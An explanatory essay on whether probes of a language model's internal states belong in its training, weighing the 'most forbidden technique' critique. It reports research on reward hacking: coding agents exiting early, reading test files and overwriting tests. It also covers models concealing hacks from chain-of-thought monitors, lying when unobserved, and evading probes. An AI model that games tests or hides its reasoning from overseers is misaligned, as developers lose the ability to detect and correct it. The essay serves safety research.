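# The case for using a model's internal states in its training

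## Internal states and the ways they can enter training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and behave acceptably. In this second stage, called post-training, they mostly judge the model by what it writes. Some researchers now also measure the network's internal states while it produces an answer, and use those measurements to influence how training changes the model. This practice is controversial among people who work on AI safety, because the same measurements are among the few ways to check whether a model's good behaviour is genuine.

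### Activations and probes

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations at any one layer and token form a vector, $h$, typically with a few thousand entries. Many properties of a text correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a simple way to find such a direction, which is to average the activations over prompts that bring out the property, do the same for prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. Some properties don't correspond to a single direction, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

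A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property from the activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, followed a typical recipe. They gave toxic online comments to a small open model, Gemma-3-1B, and had it write replies of up to 64 tokens. For each reply they recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over the reply's tokens. An existing text classifier supplied the labels, toxic or not toxic. On 500 labelled replies they then fitted a logistic regression,

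$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high on the toxic replies and low on the rest. They did this for each layer, kept the one where the probe separated the two classes best on fresh examples (layer 20), and used 50 more replies to choose the threshold above which a score counts as toxic. The language model itself does not change during any of this.

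Probes are cheap because the network has already computed the representations they use. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labeling 500 responses for a probe that graded answers against a rubric cost about $2.43. However, it matters how the activations are read. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, took activations only at the last token of a response, from the middle layer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried both last-token and averaged readings but dropped them because the scores depended heavily on response length and the model under training evaded them as its answers grew longer. They chose a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

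The threshold determines both the true positive rate (the share of bad responses that the probe flags) and the false positive rate (the share of good responses that it flags). Wong and colleagues applied a deception probe to programming answers, some of which cheated by overwriting the tests meant to grade them. The first three columns below give their measurements at three thresholds. The last two apply those rates to an imaginary batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of which cheat.

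| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Cheats caught (of 100) | Good answers flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 13 | 7 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 51 | 86 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 88 | 357 |

At the lowest threshold the probe misses few bad answers, but four in five of the answers it flags are good. The table also shows that the thresholds were poorly calibrated for programming answers. The researchers had chosen them to give false positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent on the probe's own validation data, but the 10 per cent threshold gave a rate of nearly 40 per cent on the programming answers. On material similar to its training data, a probe can achieve a much better balance between missed cases and false positives. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector caught 99.8 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 25 per cent, and about 35 per cent of lies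 with almost no false positives.

### Losses, rewards and the KL penalty

Training adjusts a model's weights, and it can do so from two kinds of score. A loss is a formula that developers compute from the network's own numbers, with every step differentiable. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. A reward is a score for a finished response, and it can come from anywhere: a person, a second model, a program that runs the submitted code. Nobody needs to be able to differentiate it. Reinforcement learning has the model write responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the basic update, which for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ comes to

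$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy (the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing responses), $\theta$ denotes its weights and $J$ is the average reward. The reward $R$ appears only as a multiplier that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers a response's probability, in practice after subtracting a baseline such as the average reward for the same prompt. It contains no information about why the response scored as it did.

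Any learned score has errors, and a policy that maximises the score alone may end up exploiting them, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a KL penalty. The training objective becomes

$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over text the policy writes, of the log-ratio between the probabilities that the two models give that text. If the policy chooses a token with probability 0.5 where the reference model would have given it 0.05, that token contributes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and the number $\beta$ sets how much this costs. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning models switch the penalty off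 entirely.

A KL penalty compares output probabilities, not activations, so two models with zero divergence can still compute the same answers in different ways. This leaves a gap when training uses internal-state signals, because the penalty discourages strange text but limits changes inside the network only to the extent that they affect the text.

### Where a probe can enter

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists the main ways to use internal states in training: including a probe's score in the loss, including it in the reward, or altering activations during training. Other work uses probes earlier, to prepare the training data. These methods differ most in how much information about the probe reaches the model it is meant to evaluate.

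The loss reveals the most. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's output to the ordinary training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\, p(h),$$

and let gradients flow back through the probe into the language model. For a logistic probe the slope of $p$ with respect to the activations is $p(1-p)\,w$, which is the probe's own weight vector multiplied by a number. Every update therefore contains the exact direction in which to move the activations to lower the score, thousands of numbers' worth of information, and nothing in the probe term requires the text to improve along with the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, uses a gentler version. Its loss penalises each token's activations only until they lie a fixed margin inside the acceptable region, and a KL term on harmless conversations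 holds the rest of the model's behaviour in place.

When the score enters as a reward, the model receives one number per response. Wong and colleagues mostly used a binary penalty. If the probe's score crossed the threshold, the response lost as much reward as a correct answer earns. Their policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, so an update could reflect which of the 16 the probe had penalized, but not the direction $w$. If the probe runs on the policy's own activations, the reward depends on the policy's weights, and the full derivative of the average reward has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R]$. The loss route uses this term, but standard reinforcement learning leaves it out. This is a reason to expect the reward route to give the policy a harder learning problem and to degrade the probe less, although Wong and colleagues found that activations can shift away from a probe under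 a reward penalty too.

A probe can also influence training less directly, by labelling the training data. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz sampled five replies to each prompt and used a probe to score their toxicity. They took the lowest-scoring reply as preferred and the highest-scoring as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The model learns from the probe's ranking of the two replies. Because the pairs exist before training starts, the model also can't try new responses and learn from how the probe scores them.

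A probe can also route responses to different reviewers. In the scheme that Cundy and Gleave studied, flagged responses go to expensive reviewers who recognise lies, and the rest go to cheap ones who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth. They simulated this by scoring an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The probe thus influences the model through the reviewers' preferences, but its errors influence the model too, because a lie it misses earns the highest score.

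Of the data routes, screening gives the model the least information. Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from the calculation, so the reward neither raised nor lowered their probability, and they did not count in the average against which the other answers were compared. The KL penalty still applied to them. Screening doesn't punish the model for flagged answers, but the model can still learn from their omission, because bad answers that the probe misses earn their reward and those it flags do not.

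Altering the activations requires no score. Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction to $h$. Ablation removes the concept, and *MidSteer* (2026) defines the removal as a projection: for a direction $s$ of length one, $h$ becomes $h - (h \cdot s)\,s$, which has no component along $s$. If developers steer or ablate during training, the model learns its task with the concept artificially present or absent. The intervention changes what later layers receive, and the weights can adapt to it. But no term in the objective rewards the model for moving its activations toward or away from the concept, so any pressure to undo the change has to come from the task itself.

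### Which model, which probe, which property

Post-training already relies on something close to a probe. The standard reward model that Lambert describes is a language model with one added linear layer, which turns the last token's final activations into a score. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that this is basically a probe, and that nothing bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. The comparison is only partly fair, because the linear layer reads the activations of the reward model, a separate network that stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can influence the score only through the text it writes.

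A probe can have the same protection if it runs on a frozen copy, an unchanging earlier version of the policy. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct its own factual errors by passing each correction through the original model and scoring it from that model's activations. With a frozen copy, representation evasion, in which the policy's activations shift so that the probe misreads them, cannot raise the reward. Semantic evasion, in which the policy moves towards bad responses that the probe misjudged from the start, still can, because the probe misjudges them on the frozen copy too. The copy also only reads text that the policy produced, so a lie that depends on something the policy learned during training may leave no trace in the copy's activations. Running the probe on the live model avoids that limit but exposes the probe to both kinds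 of evasion. Wong and colleagues used the live model because they consider it the most realistic arrangement for large training runs, and they note that many earlier studies used frozen copies. Results from the two arrangements are therefore not interchangeable.

In a "frozen probe", the probe's own weights stay fixed, whichever model it reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares these with probes that take a few more fitting steps after every model update, and with probes fitted from scratch each time. Refitting requires no new labels, because the same labelled texts can be run through the changed model to get new activations. Nanda suspects that regular refitting makes training both more effective and more dangerous. If a model escapes one fixed probe, another probe can probably still read the property, but training against a probe refitted every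 hundred steps may leave no representation that any simple probe can find. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, however, new probes still worked after continuous refitting, which is evidence against this danger.

The risk to later audits also depends on which property a probe measures. Nanda guesses that using probes for pure capabilities, such as writing tidier code or adapting to a user's language and culture, does much less damage to those audits than using them to make a model safe. The rubric grader in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* seems to carry little risk, since few auditors will need to read from a model's internal states whether an answer met its marking scheme. Training on a deception probe is more worrying because deception is what auditors most want to detect. In practice, capability and safety uses are hard to separate. Preventing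 reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers intended, makes a model both safer and more useful. Nanda lists it as both kinds of use and warns that it might weaken the detection of deception in general.

Supporters of training on internal states argue that these states contain evidence about a model's behaviour that its text does not, and that developers should use the best evidence they have to shape the model. Critics who call it "the most forbidden technique" argue that the model may learn to hide what a probe detects. The behaviour would then remain, and developers would have no way to see it.

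## The case for keeping interpretability out of training

Critics usually quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2022 list of dangers, he wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." When developers optimise a system against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", he argued, part of the optimisation produces more aligned thoughts and part produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

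Yudkowsky offered item 27 as a reason for pessimism, not as advice. He adds in item 31 that a system which understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour in order to deceive, so developers cannot rely on that behaviour to tell whether it is deceiving them. In item 26 he adds that finding a murderous plan inside a medium-strength model does not show how to build a stronger model without one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned item 27 into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by some method M, and developers analyse M with an interpretability technique T. His rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Developers rely on T to detect misbehaviour, and he expects training on it to destroy that ability in the cases where they need it.

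### From detection errors to concealment

The argument starts from the mistakes that detectors make. At its middle threshold, Wong and colleagues' deception probe flagged 51 per cent of cheats and 9.6 per cent of good answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each flag carries a penalty of 1, and a cheat always passes the tests. A cheat then keeps 0.49 on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ keeps $s - 0.096$. Cheating therefore earns more reward on every problem that the model solves honestly less than about 59 per cent of the time. The lowest threshold reduces that figure only to 52 per cent, because it also takes a lot of reward away from honest answers.

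Each training update also makes unflagged cheats more common, because they earn full reward while flagged ones earn nothing. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, describes a system with two available deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the alarm. If the other plan ever occurs by chance, the reward makes it more frequent, and a plan that partly evades the alarm can be a step toward one that fully evades it. Byrnes is looking for a brain-like design in which training on internal states would be safe, but calls the straightforward version for language models "almost definitely a very bad idea". He makes an exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but thinks it is unlikely to be achieved.

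Yudkowsky's item leaves open how fast this happens, since it uses "partially" twice without giving proportions. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum post in favour of training on interpretability, bases its reply on that omission. If an accurate probe clears 16 of 32 sampled answers, almost all of the 16 will have passed because the model did not cheat, so training mostly reinforces not cheating.

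I think this reply is right about accurate probes, but it needs them to be very accurate.

 

If half of all answers involve cheating and the probe performs as it did at the middle threshold above, 35 per cent of the answers it passes involve cheating. If the probe instead missed 1 per cent of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones, the share would be 1 per cent. The post also concedes that its reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that works out how to subvert the probe.

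The last step of the argument is that training against a detector weakens the evidence it gives the developer. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of true statements. Before training, the absence of a flag is good evidence that a statement is true, because it is 9.5 times as likely after a true statement as after a lie (0.95 against 0.10). If the model is then trained until the detector almost never fires, this ratio falls towards 1. The model may have become honest or learned to lie undetected, and the developer cannot tell which from the detector's readings alone.

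### Interpretability as a test set

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar but more hopeful position in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a "brain scan" for models that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it like a doctor who gives a patient an MRI, prescribes a drug, and then scans again to see whether the drug is working.

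On this view, interpretability serves as a test set for alignment. In machine learning, a test set is a group of examples kept out of training so that the model's score on them estimates how it will do on new ones. Training on the test set raises the score but makes it an unreliable estimate. The medical comparison breaks down in the same way if the drug changes what the scanner shows, because a clean second scan would then be little evidence about the disease.

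But a doctor does act on the scan, and so would a developer. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a cautious way to do this, in which developers track an internal measure of reward hacking during a run and stop when it rises. They find and fix the training tasks that the model has learned to exploit, rewind to before the hacking began, and resume training. The measure is never part of the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it.

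Zvi would still count this as pressure on the detector, since any use of its findings that affects a model selects for whatever the detector misses. OpenAI researchers have raised the same worry about fixing only the faults a monitor reveals, although they had found no evidence of the effect. But some uses apply far more pressure than others. A decision to keep or discard a finished model passes on at most one bit of information from the detector. A reward penalty on 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems passes on up to 16,000 bits, and a loss term reveals the probe's direction itself. A rule against every use would make the detector worthless, so in practice the rule has to limit the amount of pressure.

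Hidden bad habits accumulate as training is repeated. Suppose each round of capability training gives a model ten new bad habits, and a detector finds nine of them, which further training then removes. One hidden habit remains after the first round and ten remain after the tenth, yet the detector finds nothing wrong with the model at the end of any round. The real result could be worse, because new habits may develop from the hidden ones and go undetected for the same reason.

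Some people conclude from this that the technique is acceptable under certain conditions. Developers could train against interpretability once, at the very end, do no capability training afterwards, and run their evaluations on the version from before that step. Any problems the training missed would then have no chance to grow through further rounds. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* favors nearly the reverse order, with most of this training early on, while the model is less able to evade a probe and good motives may still take hold. The two proposals rest on different guesses about whether early alignment lasts, which the arithmetic of repeated selection cannot settle.

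### Discarding a caught model or training it

Another commenter on the same post compared the two policies directly. Suppose that each newly trained model is aligned with probability $p_a$, misaligned in a way the detector catches with probability $p_c$, and misaligned in a way it misses with probability $p_u$. A company that keeps the detector out of training discards every model it catches and trains another, until one passes. The chance that the model it ends up with is secretly misaligned is

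$$p_u + p_c\,p_u + p_c^2\,p_u + \dots = \frac{p_u}{1-p_c}.$$

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, a 40 per cent chance of being misaligned in a way the detector catches, and a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned in a way it misses. If a company uses the detector only to reject models, one that passes has a 10/60, or about 17 per cent, chance of hidden misalignment. A company that trains on the detector does better only if its model's chance is below that. In the worst case, where training makes every catchable model uncatchable, the chance is 50 per cent.

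Suppose training leaves the aligned and the uncatchable models unchanged, turns a share $f$ of the catchable ones into uncatchable ones, and fixes the rest. Training is then better than discarding caught models only if $f$ is below $p_u/(1-p_c)$, which is again 17 per cent. Discarding a caught model amounts to replacing it with a fresh draw, which goes wrong undetected 17 per cent of the time, so a repair has to go wrong less often than that.

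The threshold moves a great deal with the starting values:

| Case | Aligned | Caught | Missed | Hidden misalignment after discarding | Models trained on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 17% | 1.7 |
| Better detector | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 4% | 1.9 |
| Worse detector | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 44% | 1.1 |
| Alignment rare | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 67% | 6.7 |

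Keeping interpretability out of training is most valuable when the detector is good and aligned models are common. When aligned models are rare, discarding the models that the detector flags also selects for models that fool it, and two thirds of the models that pass are misaligned.

The calculation also assumes that each new model is an independent draw. A company that repeats the same recipe will probably get the same flaw again, which brings it closer to the last row of the table. If the detector also raised false alarms and rejected a fifth of the aligned models, the 17 per cent would become 20. The formula also omits the cost of the discarded models, which few companies would pay more than once at the scale of a frontier training run. But it omits a benefit too, since a detector kept out of training remains useful after release, when the model may change or meet new situations.

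The post's author rejected the framing altogether, arguing that a real model is rarely wholly aligned or misaligned and instead behaves well on some occasions and badly on others. On this view, a method should be judged by how much misbehaviour it removes for each unit of interpretability lost. This view better describes reward hacking in current models, while the commenter's version fits the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which a model has a settled aim and hides it.

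### The precedent of written reasoning

Developers have already seen something similar with text. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and a second model can check those steps for signs of cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when the second model's assessment is included in the reward. Zvi describes the work in detail.

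Some of the researchers' coding agents cheated by making the program exit before the tests could fail. Others wrote code that searched for the test file and returned the values it expected, or decompiled leftover files that contained the solution. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught these cheats far more accurately than one that saw only the agent's actions. Early in training, adding this monitor to the reward made the agent more capable without making it cheat more than the baseline. Later, the agent began to cheat while writing reasoning that looked harmless. The researchers also built a simpler task in which they could measure cheating independently. There, an agent penalised by the monitor cheated less than an unpenalised one but still at a fairly high rate, and the monitor no longer detected its cheating. Without the independent measure, they wrote, "we would not be able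 to tell this agent is misaligned." They advised against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

In a more recent case, Google found that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes Google's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from one small training run that was not part of any production model. Over that run, terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed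 roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

The figure of 61 per cent makes the concealment look more complete than it was. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model had learned to hide many of its hacks, but a reader of its reasoning could still have found more than six in ten. The size of the effect may depend on the model family. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their chain of thought contains.

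Leaving the chain of thought out of the penalty removes one cause of misleading reasoning, but others remain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This is probably because the reference model would rarely write about hacking, so the KL penalty discourages such sentences. Commenting on the OpenAI results, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made the more general point that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can leave its deception out of its chain of thought.

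### How far the precedent applies to activations

Byrnes argues that training can undermine a detector if the detector's score shapes the same part of the system that the detector reads. He thinks this is true whether the detector is a linear probe or a team of people who pause the model and study its activations for a week before giving a score. If he is right, the results from written reasoning apply directly to activations.

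The arguments against training on interpretability apply best when a probe's score is part of the loss. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* supports the general approach but predicts that this version will fail. Reward hacking involves circuits throughout the network, while the probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can rotate that one representation slightly much more easily than it can rebuild the circuits.

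The analogy is weaker when the score is used only as a reward. A chain of thought consists of tokens sampled from the policy, and reinforcement learning directly raises or lowers the probability of each one. A sentence such as "I'll skip the tests" becomes rarer once it lowers the reward. Activations are not sampled, so the pressure on them is less direct than it was on the text in the OpenAI and Google runs.

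A model can easily leave a sentence out of its chain of thought if it doesn't need that sentence to reach its answer. But its activations carry the computation that produces the answer, so a model that cheats deliberately has to represent somewhere in them what it is doing. If a probe stops detecting the cheating, developers can refit it, whereas reading a chain of thought more closely will not recover sentences the model left out. The old labelled texts will work for refitting only while they resemble the ways the model now cheats.

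## The case that outputs alone are too weak a signal

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that training on outputs gives no guarantee about the process inside the model that produces them. A model might answer honestly because it aims to be honest, or because it has worked out that honest answers score well in training. Scoring well helps with almost any aim a model could have, so a capable enough model will tend to score well whatever its motives.

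### What output training cannot separate

Suppose one model never lies, while a second lies whenever that helps it, except when it judges that its developers are watching. If the second model always recognises training, both earn the same reward there, and no score computed from their training responses can distinguish them. Now suppose the second model mistakes one training task in 1,000 for real use and lies, and the grader catches the lie and gives it 0 where an honest answer earns 1. Its average reward is 0.999, compared with 1 for the honest model. Training can close this gap by making the second model honest or by making it better at recognising training, and either change raises the reward by 0.001.

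Besides reward, a model's architecture and earlier training influence what it learns by making some solutions easier to reach than others. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, considers this influence vague. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath argues that developers have had to either write a program by hand or accept any algorithm that computes the right outputs on the training inputs. McGrath wants developers to be able to specify more than the outputs without specifying every step.

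McGrath also complains that training discards too much feedback. An expert who reviews an answer can explain which step went wrong and why, but standard methods reduce the review to one number or a preference between two answers. Goodfire is working on ways to direct such comments at the parts of the network they concern.

In principle, developers who knew how a model represents its goals could skip training and edit the network directly, connecting "good" to the right place and disconnecting "deception". *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes such editing as much harder than detection. Researchers may learn that a certain direction is active whenever a model cheats, but not know which weights to change to stop it. Training needs only the detector, because gradient descent finds the changes to the weights.

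Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that some goals may be much easier to specify from internal states. The examples are whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was training or watching it. For example, the two models above produce identical text, but the second model's choice depends on whether it is being watched, so it has to represent that somewhere in its activations.

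A probe for a model's representation that it is being tested would not be enough to identify dishonesty, because an honest model may also notice the test. Penalizing it for noticing would not teach it anything about honesty. The difference between an honest model and a dishonest one is whether noticing the test changes the answer. Developers could investigate this by ablating the concept of being tested and comparing the model's answers with and without it, provided that the ablation removed the model's awareness of the test and nothing else.

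Internal states may also be harder to fake than text. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a hypothetical classifier, trained on scans of a person's brain, that detects that person's lies with 99.9 per cent accuracy, even lies the person barely recognises as lies. Fooling it seems much harder than telling a plausible story. A commenter replied that the person could experiment until the classifier reacted less. The answer was that in standard reinforcement learning the reward arrives only after the model has finished thinking, so the model cannot experiment in this way. This answer addresses deliberate evasion, but not the chance evasions that Byrnes describes.

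### An isolated demand for rigor

Nanda's second argument is about consistency, as Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internal states differently from other training targets. All training optimises a model against some proxy for the desired behaviour. By convention, developers may do this to a model's behaviour but not to its chain of thought, and hardly anyone has tried it on internal states. Nanda warns against an "isolated demand for rigor", which means holding one thing to a standard that its accepted alternatives would also fail. For example, reward models make mistakes that policies exploit, but nobody concludes that developers should stop using them. Nanda thinks whether to train on internal states depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish.

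A commenter on the post replied with a version of the test-set argument. Behaviour comes at the end of a causal chain, after the activations and then the chain of thought. A developer who trains on behaviour can check the result against the chain of thought, and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing earlier in the chain to check, and the activations may only have stopped showing it.

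This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, because it doesn't need probes to be worse proxies than reward models. But it supports a narrower rule than a complete ban. Developers need at least one upstream detector that training has not compromised, and Nanda points out that "model internals" covers many possible detectors. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept could also fail while probes for other concepts keep working. The commenter's argument is strongest if all of these detectors fail together, which experiments would need to establish.

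When developers know the right answer, they can also still catch a false statement by checking the model's output, whatever the activations look like. But they most want a signal from the activations when they can't verify the answer, and the commenter's worry applies fully in those cases.

### Researching the method and building it

Supporters of this work disagree about how much they already know. Nanda does not know whether using internal states to train frontier models would do more good than harm, and wants research to find out. Open questions include how much harder a probe is to break when no gradients pass through it, and whether training against one probe also damages other interpretability tools. Nanda thinks hardly any research in the area would be clearly harmful now, because even work aimed purely at capabilities would teach researchers something about safety.

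Goodfire presents what it calls intentional design as the future of AI development and is building the tools for it. McGrath compares a training run to an expensive lottery ticket, because developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again, with little ability to steer during the run. But McGrath calls the proposed ways to keep an independent check "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run. McGrath also expects some of the critics' concerns to prove correct and rule out certain directions.

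For now, Nanda and Goodfire both recommend experiments before frontier use. Nanda could accept a finding that the approach should be dropped, while Goodfire has organised a research programme around making some version of it work. The commenter who defended held-out detectors had a worry that applies to both: AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect a danger. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for concealment, and that measuring the danger is a priority.

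### Whether internal states contain more than outputs

The case for training on internal states assumes that they contain useful information that outputs lack. In one sense they can't contain less. Suppose a model must answer yes or no. It computes activations $h$, turns them into a margin $m$ (its score for "yes" minus its score for "no"), and answers $A$ according to whether the margin is positive. Each step depends only on the one before, so for any fact $V$,

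$$I(V;h) \ge I(V;m) \ge I(V;A),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use a closely related result. But the inequality describes an ideal reader. A linear probe fitted to a limited set of examples will miss some of what the activations contain, and a good reader of the text may do better. What matters for training is whether a probe that developers can afford extracts more than they could get from the outputs.

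Early evidence suggested that a model's internal states can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than its output probabilities can. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four models on ten datasets. They compared methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On trivia questions, a probe trained on the internal states of Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.85, while the best score based on output probabilities reached 0.75. On mathematics, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. The probe worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On the last token of the response, its trivia score fell to 0.71, below the best output-based score.

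They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little where the model usually gave the right answer, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, such as questions on which the model mostly gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. However, a probe trained on one kind of task rarely beat output probabilities on another, so Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate representations of truthfulness. A developer who used such a probe to reward honesty would need labelled examples from every kind of task the probe was meant to cover.

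Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge an exact definition. For a question $q$, they form the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde a$. A scoring method $S$ then gives the model a level of knowledge

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right],$$

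the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities.

In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Two answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would write them put the correct one first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether each was true did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

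They repeated this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question. The probe's $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best output-based score (57 per cent higher for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama). In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the output-based scores had no such training.

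The practical gain was much smaller. The models answered 21.2 per cent of questions correctly when they wrote the most likely token at each step, and 23.7 per cent when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. A perfect chooser would have reached 44.3 per cent. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the samples wherever the model had failed to produce it, the probe's score rose to 32 per cent. Reinforcement learning can make an answer more likely only if the model writes it at least occasionally, so a probe couldn't reward a right answer that never appears. It could still penalise the wrong answers and perhaps teach the model to admit ignorance.

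Later work has narrowed the claim. Villuri and colleagues gave small models 1,200 logical conclusions, half valid and half made invalid by one change of meaning, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time. Its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones almost perfectly, but the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them to a large extent.

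| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy when choosing yes or no | AUC of the yes/no margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model gave higher margins to valid conclusions, but all its margins were positive, so it always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off, which requires no access to hidden layers, raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and including four worked examples in the prompt raised it by about as much. In the larger models, the probe added only about 0.01 to the AUC. It still added some information, since a probe correctly classified 63 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged.

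A misplaced cut-off can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The results may differ from those of the logic experiment because the logic problems supplied all the necessary information in the prompt, while the factual questions required the models to recall obscure names. But the logic experiment still shows that researchers should compare a probe with the model's output probabilities as well as its text. A developer can read those probabilities from any model it trains, and they may contain much of the information that supporters hope to get from deeper layers.

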